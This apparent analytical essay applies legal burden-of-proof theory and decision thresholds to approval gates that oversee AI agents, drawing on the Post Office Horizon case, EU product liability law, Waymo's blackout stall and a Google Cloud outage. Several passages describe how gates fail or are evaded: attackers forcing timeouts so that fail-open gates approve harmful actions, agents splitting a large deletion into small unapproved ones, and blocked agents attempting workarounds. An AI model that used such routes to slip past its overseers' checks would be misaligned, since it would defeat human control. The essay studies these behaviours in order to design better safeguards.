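In theory, this presumption is easy to rebut. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working correctly. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was.

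Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's figures. Faults in the software made those figures unreliable. Parliament quashed the convictions through a special Act that became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice*, 2025).

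Most defendants could not even cast doubt on Horizon. They could say that the figures were wrong but could not show why. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that they were not computer experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate a fault.

Hay and Spier's rule helps to explain why the presumption was appealing and why it failed. Suppose a fault had affected one disputed account in 50. Making defendants prove the fault would then be cheaper overall than making the Post Office prove that the system worked, as long as a defendant's proof cost less than 49 times as much as the Post Office's. But the rule works only if a defendant with a good case can prove it, and someone with no access to the system can't. The Post Office could also have spread the cost of one thorough examination over hundreds of prosecutions, while each defendant would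 have had to pay for one alone.

Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, blames an unreliable system and a management in denial as well as the presumption. Section 69 might not have prevented every conviction, because a prosecutor who sincerely trusted Horizon could have found a witness to vouch for it. But it would have made the Post Office address whether Horizon was working properly in each case.

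The government has been reconsidering the presumption since January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether it was still suitable. The ministry wants any reform to cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It points out that courts rely on computer evidence in large numbers of routine cases, including driving offences. In September 2026, the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

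Members of the House of Lords have pressed for faster change. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the amendment after the minister replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

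A narrower reform is now under discussion. In its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee expressed concern about "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish in every case that a computer was working. It still approved draft rules on computer output, which ministers were to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not amend the parts on evidence, and none of these steps has removed the presumption.

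An overseer that treats an agent's log as correct until someone disproves it uses the same presumption. This is reasonable for routine entries, since demanding proof that the logging software worked would slow every inquiry. But if the log is the main evidence against a person, such as an employee it names as approving a payment, that person needs access to fault reports and similar complaints from others. Without that access, the person, like the sub-postmasters, would have the right to challenge the log but little evidence to support the challenge.

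### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union has taken a different approach in its new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which leaves the burden of proof with the person who claims that a product harmed them but requires the defendant to disclose evidence it holds. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

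The directive expressly counts software as a product. It covers only harm to individuals, which includes the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A company could not claim under it for the loss of 40,000 business files, but a person could claim for family photographs that a defective agent destroyed.

That person would have to prove that the agent was defective, that the photographs were lost, and that the defect caused the loss. The maker probably has the best evidence about the defect and whether it caused the loss. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can require the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which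 matters when the evidence is thousands of log entries. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants in a similar way.

The directive then sets out several presumptions.

| Basic fact | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
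| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The first presumption treats a defendant's silence as evidence, much as in Hay and Spier's videotape example. The requirement of a plausible claim limits the speculative demands an overseer could make if it were able to ask questions freely. The last presumption goes beyond the problem of access, because it also helps a claimant who has seen the evidence and still can't prove the case. Stein's argument would not support this extra help, so the presumption needs a different justification, such as a judgement that injured people should not bear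 the risk of a product too complex for them to explain.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. A maker that failed to disclose its logs could, for example, try to show by other means that the software was not defective. The directive's articles do not specify how much evidence a rebuttal requires, so they leave open the question that divided Thayer and Morgan, which is whether contrary evidence is enough or the defendant has to persuade the court. Because the directive applies only to new products, court judgments on this question will take some time to appear.

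The directive requires defendants to disclose evidence they have, but it does not require anyone to keep logs, so an agent's maker that recorded nothing would have nothing to disclose. The claimant might still benefit from the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, but would first have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

An overseer can close this gap by requiring operators to keep logs and treating a log that is missing without a good explanation as a failure to produce evidence. Hay and Spier's comparison should then include the cost of logging, because an operator has to log every action even though only a few will be disputed. In the example with a 2% rate of harm, moving the burden to the operator saves $20.40 per dispute. If one deletion in 100 leads to a dispute, the savings on proof alone cover the cost of logging only if it is less than about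 20 cents per deletion. If the overseer would otherwise have to reconstruct every disputed deletion, logging is worth up to $19.80 per deletion.

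## How can an overseer work out which default costs less?

An overseer can choose between blocking and allowing timed-out actions by estimating how bad the mistakes under each default would be. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) shows how courts and regulators can do this. Most of his article is about penalties for past conduct, but one section covers permission for future conduct, such as driving licences, zoning and merger approvals. An overseer at an approval gate makes the same kind of decision.

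### How many, how likely and how costly

Suppose a reviewer gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks anything above 70. If the operator lowers the cutoff to 69, the gate will also block actions that score 70. Some of those would have done harm and others would not. Kaplow compares the benefit of stopping the harmful ones with the loss from stopping the harmless ones, and calculates each as the product of three factors.

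| Factor | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number that arrive in a week | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share that score exactly 70 | 20% | 1% |
| Average effect of blocking one | Gain of $4,990 | Loss of $10 |
| Product | Gain of $9,980 | Loss of about $1,000 |

In this example, each action is worth $10 to the user, perhaps in saved staff time, and a harmful one does $5,000 of damage. Blocking a harmful action therefore gains $4,990, the damage avoided minus the $10 the user loses. The operator should keep lowering the cutoff until, at the next score, the gain from blocking harmful actions equals the loss from blocking harmless ones.

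Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, rearranges the comparison to separate the evidence from everything else. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often harmful actions produce a piece of evidence than harmless ones do. For a score of 70 it is 20% divided by 1%, or 20. The gate should block if:

*likelihood ratio > (harmless actions ÷ harmful actions) × (loss from blocking a harmless one ÷ gain from blocking a harmful one)*

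Here the right-hand side is 999 × ($10 ÷ $4,990), or about 2, so a score of 70 is easily strong enough.

### Why a 50% threshold leaves out the stakes

If an overseer used the ordinary civil standard and blocked an action only when it was more likely to be harmful than not, it could allow more damage than the work is worth. That standard amounts to Kaplow's comparison without the third factor. About 102 actions a week score 70, and two of them are harmful, so each has roughly a 2% chance of doing harm. A 50% rule would allow them all, and the operator would get about $1,000 worth of work and $10,000 of damage.

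The 50% rule minimises harm only if mistakes in both directions are equally harmful, which Kaplow thinks would be a coincidence. A driving examiner, for example, should demand different levels of confidence for an ordinary licence and for one to carry hazardous substances.

The stakes can also favour permission. In another of Kaplow's examples, an activity is 80% likely to be harmful, but the loss from wrongly prohibiting it would be 100 times the gain from rightly prohibiting it. Further evidence of harm with a likelihood ratio of 10 would still not justify a ban.

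### The break-even probability

The calculation is simpler if the overseer already has an estimate of the risk. Suppose an action is worth *b* and does harm *H* with probability *p*. Allowing it yields *b − pH* on average, and blocking it yields nothing, so the overseer should block it when *p* is greater than *b/H*. If *b* is $10 and *H* is $5,000, this break-even probability is 0.2%.

Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. At the gate, that is $10 ÷ ($10 + $4,990), or 0.2% again.

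The average action in the example has a 0.1% risk, so its expected harm is $5. If the overseer knows nothing else about an action, the gate should allow it.

The threshold depends heavily on whether someone can undo the damage. If restoring the earlier state would cost only $12, the break-even probability would be 83%, which helps explain why Claude Code lets agents edit project files without review. The same deletion can justify different defaults depending on whether the storage service lets users recover deleted files for a time. An operator should therefore set a default for each kind of action rather than one for the whole gate.

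### When a timeout is evidence of harm

Kaplow's tribunal always has evidence to weigh, but when a review times out, the only new evidence may be the timeout itself. How much that helps an overseer judge whether the action is harmful depends on how often harmful and harmless actions each time out.

If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful and 2% of the harmless ones time out, then 1,998 harmless actions time out. The table shows how the timeout rate among harmful actions affects which default costs less.

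| Harmful actions that time out | Risk of a timed-out action | Value of allowing all timed-out actions | Damage from allowing them | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (one action) | 0.05% | $19,990 | $5,000 | Allow |
| 2% (two actions) | 0.1% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Allow |
| 6% (six actions) | 0.3% | $20,040 | $30,000 | Block |

In the second row, harmful and harmless actions time out equally often, so a timeout doesn't change the risk. In the third, harmful actions are three times as likely to time out, so a timeout triples the odds of harm from 1:999 to 3:999. The better default changes when harmful actions are about twice as likely as harmless ones to time out, as Kaplow's formula predicts.

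A timeout is evidence about whether a request is harmful only to the extent that harmful and harmless requests time out at different rates. If the reviewer's servers are down, every request times out whatever it contains, so the overseer should do what it would have done without a reviewer. Harmful requests may time out more often if a human reviewer puts difficult requests aside, or less often if the reviewer rejects obviously dangerous requests within seconds and leaves dull ones unanswered. A gate that records the cause of each timeout could use a different default for each cause.

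An operator can estimate the rates by having people check a sample of timed-out actions, but the sample must be large. If they check 1,000 actions and find no harmful ones, the true risk could still be about 0.3%, which is above the break-even probability. They would need to check about 1,500, with no harmful ones, to be reasonably confident that the risk was below 0.2%.

### What the agent does after a block

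So far, a block has cost the full $10. If the agent can recover half of that value by a safe route, a block costs only $5 and the break-even probability falls to 0.1%. The average action, which the gate should have allowed when a block cost $10, is now exactly at the threshold.

Recovering half the value may be optimistic. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate that denies an action if the agent has not met its requirements, such as getting the user's confirmation. Across five models, agents met the requirement and completed the action after 5.5% of denials, or 9.1% if the gate explained what was missing. If 9.1% of the value were recoverable, the break-even probability would be 0.18%. The recovery rate for harmless actions may be higher, because some of the denied actions should not have gone ahead.

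Recovery also seems to depend on whether the block was correct. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a gate blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. The gate also mistakenly blocked nine authorised actions, and in none of those cases did the agent achieve the authorised result. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an overseer should assume little recovery at a 0.3% risk, because nearly every block would stop a harmless action.

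*AgentGuard* (2026), a study of rules that software learned from coding agents' past mistakes, found that agents recovered more often. In 300 runs, the rules prevented an abnormal action 129 times, and in 100 of those cases the agent still finished all the harmless work. Across all 300 runs, the agent lost some harmless work in 55.

A blocked agent may also try something worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adds this possibility to the formula as a "continuation gap", the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. A safe route worth $5 makes the gap −$5, which gives the 0.1% threshold. If the agent instead tended to try workarounds that added $5 of expected harm, the gap would be +$5 and the threshold would rise to 0.3%.

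Ray measured the overall effect of a gate by running an agent 949 times under attack, with and without one. A strict gate, which blocked 78% of the agent's calls, cut successful attacks from 45 to four. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 25.4% to 18.0%, or by about 70 tasks. The agent lost about 1.7 completed tasks for each attack prevented, which is worthwhile if a successful attack does more damage than losing that many tasks. But if attacks were a thousand times rarer in ordinary use and the gate still blocked as much harmless work, the agent would lose about 1,700 tasks for each attack prevented.

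In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. Blocking reduced the number of successful attacks overall, but it also enabled some by changing what the agent did next.

### Paying to ask or wait

An overseer can sometimes pay for an answer instead of guessing. Pattern recognition researchers call this a reject option. Software that reads printed characters, for example, can decline to classify a smudged one and pass it to a person. Chow (1970) described the best rule for when to do so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) says the software should abstain when even its best guess has an expected loss greater than the cost of abstaining. Under the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), if every mistake costs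 $1 and abstaining costs 10 cents, the software should classify a character only if it is more than 90% sure.

At the gate, if an action's risk is *p*, allowing it has an expected loss of *p* × $4,990 and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $10. At a risk of 0.1%, allowing the action loses $4.99 on average and blocking it loses $9.99. The overseer would therefore allow it without further information, and a perfectly reliable answer is worth up to $4.99. For a timed-out action with a 0.3% risk, the overseer would do better to block, and such an answer is worth up to $9.97.

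| Cost of asking | Allow without asking | Ask | Block without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Risk below 0.04% | 0.04% to 80% | Above 80% |
| $9 | Risk below 0.18% | 0.18% to 10% | Above 10% |
| $10 | Risk below 0.2% | Never | Above 0.2% |

When asking is cheap, an automatic block is rarely the best choice, even for actions that are probably harmful. Answers from a less reliable reviewer are worth less. With the error rates Anthropic measured for its two-stage reviewer in March 2026, an answer about the 0.1% action would be worth about $4.10 instead of $4.99.

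*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates a similar threshold for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. A wrong repair adds a penalty equal to ten retries, and a question adds a penalty equal to three. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is one retry, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it is ten, the robot should never ask.

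Pathak and Krishna found that the AI models they tested asked about equally often when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and that the models' stated confidence had no relation to whether they were right. They conclude that measured accuracy and stated costs should determine when a robot asks. This is also a reason to put the decision in the gate's own software rather than leave it to the agent.

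Waiting for an answer also costs money, so the same arithmetic can set the length of a timeout. Suppose another hour's delay costs $1, and the gate will block the 0.3% action if no answer comes. An answer would save $9.97, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of getting one in the next hour is above about 10%. If that chance falls over time, the timeout should expire when the chance drops below about 10%.

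The delay does less harm if the agent can do something else in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. In the paper's model, the agent can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds it.

### When people know the default

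The calculations so far assume that the choice of default doesn't affect which actions occur. In Kaplow's main model, which covers penalties for past conduct, the evidence requirement changes what people do. A weaker requirement deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones.

In a dollar version of Kaplow's example, lowering the evidence requirement raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from $100 to $110. This deters people who would have gained an amount between the two. If each act does $300 of harm, society gains nearly $200 per act deterred. The same change might raise the expected penalty for a similar but harmless act from $10 to $12, and society loses about $11 for each of those acts deterred. Kaplow would lower the requirement until the total gain from deterring harmful acts equals the total loss from discouraging harmless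 ones.

This rule depends on how many people are close enough to the margin to change their minds, not on how many harmful and harmless acts already take place. As a result, according to Kaplow (2012) in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, demanding stronger evidence can increase the number of people whom courts wrongly penalise, because fewer people avoid the harmless act and more of those who commit it can end up in court.

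An approval gate combines both situations, because it decides on one action while its known default influences the next. The case for deterrence is clearest with attackers. If timeouts lead to approval, an attacker has a reason to cause them, perhaps by flooding the reviewer with requests or waiting until three in the morning. Suppose attackers raise the share of harmful actions that time out from 2% to 60%. The chance that a timed-out action is harmful then rises from 0.1% to 2.9%, and allowing all timed-out actions would do $300,000 of damage for about $20,600 of value.

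A fail-closed default removes this incentive. Harmful actions might then go back to timing out no more often than harmless ones, and blocking would look unnecessary from the operator's records. An operator who switched to failing open because of those records would give attackers the same incentive again.

Ray proves that two agents can behave identically in tests without a gate, even though one would stop safely after a gate blocked its action and the other would propose a new violation. No analysis of the ungated tests can distinguish them, so the operator has to test the agent with the gate running.

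Chilling is harder to see. Users who expect the gate to block evening requests may stop giving the agent work that needs approval, or do that work by hand. The log would then contain few false blocks, because users never submitted the harmless requests. An operator could check whether people submit fewer such tasks when no reviewer is on duty.

Agents can adapt to a gate even when they expect no penalty. In *LEANGUARD*, the smallest model tried each blocked action about 1.9 times when the gate gave no explanation and 1.4 times when it did. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that repeated blocks could cause escalating errors because agents encounter few refusals in training, but notes that none of the studies it covers tests this. If developers train an agent with a gate in place and reward finished tasks, it might learn to choose safer tools, but it might also learn to split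 one large deletion into many small ones that do not need approval.

### Where the estimates run out

The break-even probability is only as accurate as the estimates it is based on. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes of data work better. In the running example, the default depends on the difference between 0.1% and 0.3%, which few operators could measure.

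An overseer who cannot estimate the harm can instead calculate how large it would have to be for blocking to be cheaper. At a 0.3% risk, blocking a $10 action is cheaper if the average harm is above about $3,300. Someone who knows the system may be able to say whether the harm is above or below that amount, even if they cannot put a figure on it.

This does not help much when a few disasters account for most of the harm. If one harmful deletion in 1,000 costs $50 million, the average harm rises from $5,000 to about $55,000, and the break-even probability falls from 0.2% to 0.018%. A record of several hundred incidents could easily contain no such disaster, and its average would then be far too low.

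The formula also has a gap when losses are irreversible. It compares allowing an action now with never allowing it, but an overseer can often decide later. Suppose the folder's owner returns tomorrow and will know for certain whether anyone needs it, and another day of storage costs $1. Deleting the folder now, at a 0.1% risk, is worth $5 on average. Waiting for the owner is worth $8.99, so waiting is better even though the risk is below break-even. If the operator could restore the folder for $20, deleting it now would be worth about $9.98 and there would be no reason to wait. An operator who can reverse an agent's effects can therefore safely allow more, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing those effects when necessary.

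The formula also doesn't account for whether failures happen together. Suppose an outage leaves 2,000 actions waiting, each with a 0.1% risk of being harmful. If the risks are independent, about two of the actions will be harmful. If the risk instead comes from a 0.1% chance that an attacker controls the agent, either all 2,000 are harmful or none are. The expected damage is $10,000 whether the risks are independent or shared. That is less than the $20,000 the actions are worth, so by the formula, the overseer should allow them in both cases.

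But in the second case, the operator might lose $10 million at once. If that loss put the operator out of business and cost its customers another $50 million, the expected damage would be $60,000 and the gate should block. An operator should therefore assess a batch of actions as a single decision when the actions share a cause.

An agent's unreviewed mistakes can also affect its later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect and finds that it can make partial review the best policy, whereas without it the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. In one example, the harm expected from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

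### The precautionary reply

A critic could answer that when nobody can estimate the harm, the gate should block an action until someone shows that it is safe. This argument is strong when the worst outcome is permanent and too large for the organisation to absorb, because a single action could put it out of business even if the average harm over millions of actions is low.

Taken literally, though, the precautionary rule gives an overseer no way to choose between defaults. A rule that forbids any action with some chance of unlimited harm forbids nearly everything an agent might do. It may also forbid blocking, for example when the agent asks to install an urgent security fix at a hospital. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which proposes strict conditions for high-risk agents, accepts that failing closed can delay care, deny people a service or cause downtime. It recommends making someone responsible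 for a safe fallback.

A milder version keeps the comparison but also limits the risk of a large loss. Under the rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent proceeds only if the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from abstaining and the chance of a large loss is below a fixed cap. The cap prevents an action's value from outweighing a small chance of disaster.

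The operator still has to choose the cap, and a strict one may be impossible to meet without blocking every request. When Ray required 23 AI judges to miss no more than 5% of harmful requests, all of them had to block everything, partly because there were only 35 harmful examples to calibrate them with. With a 10% cap, one judge missed 1% of harmful requests but blocked 78% of harmless ones. To decide whether that is acceptable, the operator has to estimate what the harmless requests were worth, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

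Precaution is therefore most useful for the few actions whose worst result is permanent and too harmful to accept, and which are known to be safe to block. Deleting the only copy of a folder is one example, because keeping the folder for another week only uses storage. For most other actions, even a rough break-even estimate is a better guide. But the estimate has to include the harm from blocking many actions at once, which happens when an outage keeps the reviewer from responding.

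## What happens when many actions wait for approval at once?

When requests for approval share a cause, they can arrive faster than reviewers can answer them, and a rule that normally causes a delay of a few seconds can stop a whole fleet. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and the cars stood at intersections where the traffic lights were out, waiting for remote staff to reply.

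### A gate at dark traffic signals

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases, a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely proceed. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the car waits until somebody deals with the request, which in effect makes the check a fail-closed gate with no timeout.

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from its cars in "a matter of seconds" on average, according to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars in six US cities. The cars send some requests even when their software could confidently proceed, and the software resolves most requests before an assistant replies.

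Waymo added the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the step had worked well in smaller outages.

### The afternoon of the blackout

Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed at the dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

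Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, the executive said the places the mayor had listed were clear before 7 pm, but she did not tell him so until 8:24 pm.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately" when the city "went dark", The Voice of San Francisco reports. "Went dark" could mean the power failure or nightfall. The sun set shortly before 5 pm that day, so her account may agree with Waymo's. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

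SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, notes that Waymo blamed the surge in requests both for the slow replies that left cars stopped and for delays on the hotline people used to report those cars.

### 1,593 stops, but not 1,593 cars

Waymo at first refused to give the regulator any numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative cited trade secrets at a conference on 9 January. Waymo released the main figures three weeks later.

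| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 829 | Cars that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in that area during those hours |
| Over 96% | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself |
| 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car |

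Some accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. For example, SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but at most 829 could have. If all 829 stopped, they averaged just under two stops each, but Waymo did not state in its filing how many did.

The 96% figure shows how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that drove on after 40 minutes counts the same as one that drove on after two. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The 63 retrievals are also an imperfect measure of obstruction because they include cars that had parked out of the way.

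Much of the known harm came from very few cars. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### What California counts as a stoppage

The count of 1,593 depends on a definition in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024). A "stoppage event" has to meet three tests:

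1. The car has stopped.
2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance, which includes advice from the company's remote staff.
3. The stop lasts for a set time, which is 120 seconds for reports on individual stops and 30 seconds for fleet statistics.

The second test is hard to apply to a car that was only waiting for confirmation. A car might stop at a dark signal, ask whether it may cross, and drive on when an assistant says yes three minutes later. Its software may have been able to cross safely the whole time, held back only by Waymo's rule. The result of the test then depends on whether a car held back by a rule counts as "unable" to proceed.

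Waymo objects that nobody can be certain in every case that remote help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop by hand, and that the total may include cars that were simply stuck in traffic. The definition excludes routine stops, such as yielding to another vehicle, but a stoppage is timed from the moment the car halts, even if it first halted for a routine reason. A car that yields for 90 seconds and then waits 40 seconds for a reply could count as a 130-second stoppage.

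The commission wanted broad data. When Waymo and an industry association warned that the public might misread the data, the commission called the concern premature. But it accepted that companies needed time to work out which stops required help, so it told those already running full services that, for the first three months of 2025, they should report every stop of two minutes or more.

Waymo's objection is reasonable for any single stop. Without a review, whoever compiles the count has to presume either that the help was needed or that it wasn't. But the objection matters less for the effect on traffic, because a car that stops in an intersection for two minutes blocks traffic whether or not it needed help. A better log would record how long the car stood there, whether it asked for help, and whether a reply came before it moved. It could list the need for help as "unknown" until someone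 had checked.

### How a half-minute wait becomes 20 minutes

Nobody outside Waymo can reconstruct the queue exactly. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But a simple example with invented numbers shows how a queue can grow so quickly.

If a fleet of 800 cars has ten remote assistants, and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If the fleet sends one request a minute on an ordinary evening, an assistant is always free and a car waits 30 seconds for an answer.

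Suppose each moving car has to request confirmation every 20 minutes during a blackout. When all 800 cars are moving, they send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer. The queue grows until 400 cars are standing still. The other 400 then send only 20 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 20 minutes.

| Situation | Requests the staff can answer per minute | Wait for each car | Cars standing still at once |
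|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, ten assistants | 20 | 30 seconds | Usually none or one |
| Blackout, ten assistants | 20 | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Blackout, 15 assistants | 30 | About 7 minutes | 200 |
| Blackout, 20 assistants | 40 | About 30 seconds | About 20 |
| Blackout, ten assistants, cars ask half as often | 20 | About 30 seconds | About 10 |

The figures assume that requests arrive evenly, and bunching would lengthen the shorter waits. Even so, the same rule delays each car 40 times as long in a blackout as on an ordinary evening, which raises the break-even probability of harm in proportion. An operator who tested the rule on one car at a time would not see this extra delay.

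The last two rows show that halving the number of requests helps about as much as doubling the staff. It's also likely to be cheaper, because the extra assistants would have little to do until the next blackout.

The speed of the response also matters. In this example, the number of waiting cars grows from about 100 six minutes after the surge begins to about 370 after 55 minutes, which is roughly how long Waymo took to suspend its service.

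The real jam may have been worse than this arithmetic suggests, because some robotaxis were blocking others, as Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A reply to a blocked car is useless until the car in front of it moves. Smith, writing before most of the facts were public, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

### Who paid for Waymo's caution

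Waymo lost fares when it suspended its service, but other people bore much of the burden. A passenger who spoke to Fortune (2025) spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support from a stopped car, then gave up and got out. A ride-share driver told the regulator that he had sat in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo in the middle of the road. The city's emergency staff spent time on hold and moved some of the cars themselves. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles.

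An operator that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm done by wrongly blocking an action. Waymo, for example, would have had to count the delay to an ambulance, even though that delay would never appear in its accounts.

Letting the cars proceed without confirmation would have risked collisions with other vehicles or pedestrians. Fortune's passenger saw many people crossing the street in front of his car because the lights were out. But William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that cars able to proceed on their own could have resolved the jams.

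The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but Waymo has not said how many followed a confirmation. Even 7,000 unassisted crossings without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of about one collision in 2,300. Remote confirmation is not fully reliable either. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

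### Answering the shared question once

Waymo has made two changes to address the queue. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. A company director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

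With the second change, the regional signal, hundreds of cars no longer have to request separate confirmation that the traffic lights are dark because the power is out. Each car must still check whether anyone is in the intersection. This is more precise than a rule that lets a car go after, say, two minutes without a reply, which would release cars whenever the assistants were busy, even those whose requests had nothing to do with the blackout.

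With a shared answer, one error can also affect every car in a region. Waymo might mark the region by mistake, or its software might handle dark signals badly in heavy rain, and no assistant would be checking. The alert on unusual request volumes would not help, because the cars would have stopped sending requests.

The signal also doesn't help with other shared causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Waymo decided to pause its Bay Area rides before a forecast storm arrived. Pausing early blocks every trip, but the cars can still get out of the way and passengers have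 time to make other plans.

From 1 July 2026, California law also requires companies to connect emergency responders who call the hotline to a remote assistant within 30 seconds. SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and public transport, criticised the regulations for relying on companies to certify that they comply. It had asked for regular data on response times, which would show whether companies still met the 30-second limit during a surge.

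### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

The reviewers in San Francisco worked too slowly, but on 12 June 2025 an automated checker at Google Cloud stopped working. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which explains how this happened.

Before Google Cloud carries out a customer's request, its management software checks that the request is authorised and complies with policies such as quotas, which limit how much of a service each customer can use. Service Control is a core part of that software. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to it. The new code had a fault, but nothing triggered it until 12 June, when someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

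Without a working checker, customers' requests failed, so Google's system had in effect failed closed. Most of the failures carried the error code 503, which by web convention means that a service is unavailable, rather than 403, the usual code for a request refused for lack of permission.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40 minutes. According to Google's preliminary account in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), most regions recovered within about two hours. One large region, us-central1, took longer because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not made them use randomised exponential backoff, a standard technique in which each copy waits for random and increasingly long intervals before trying again.

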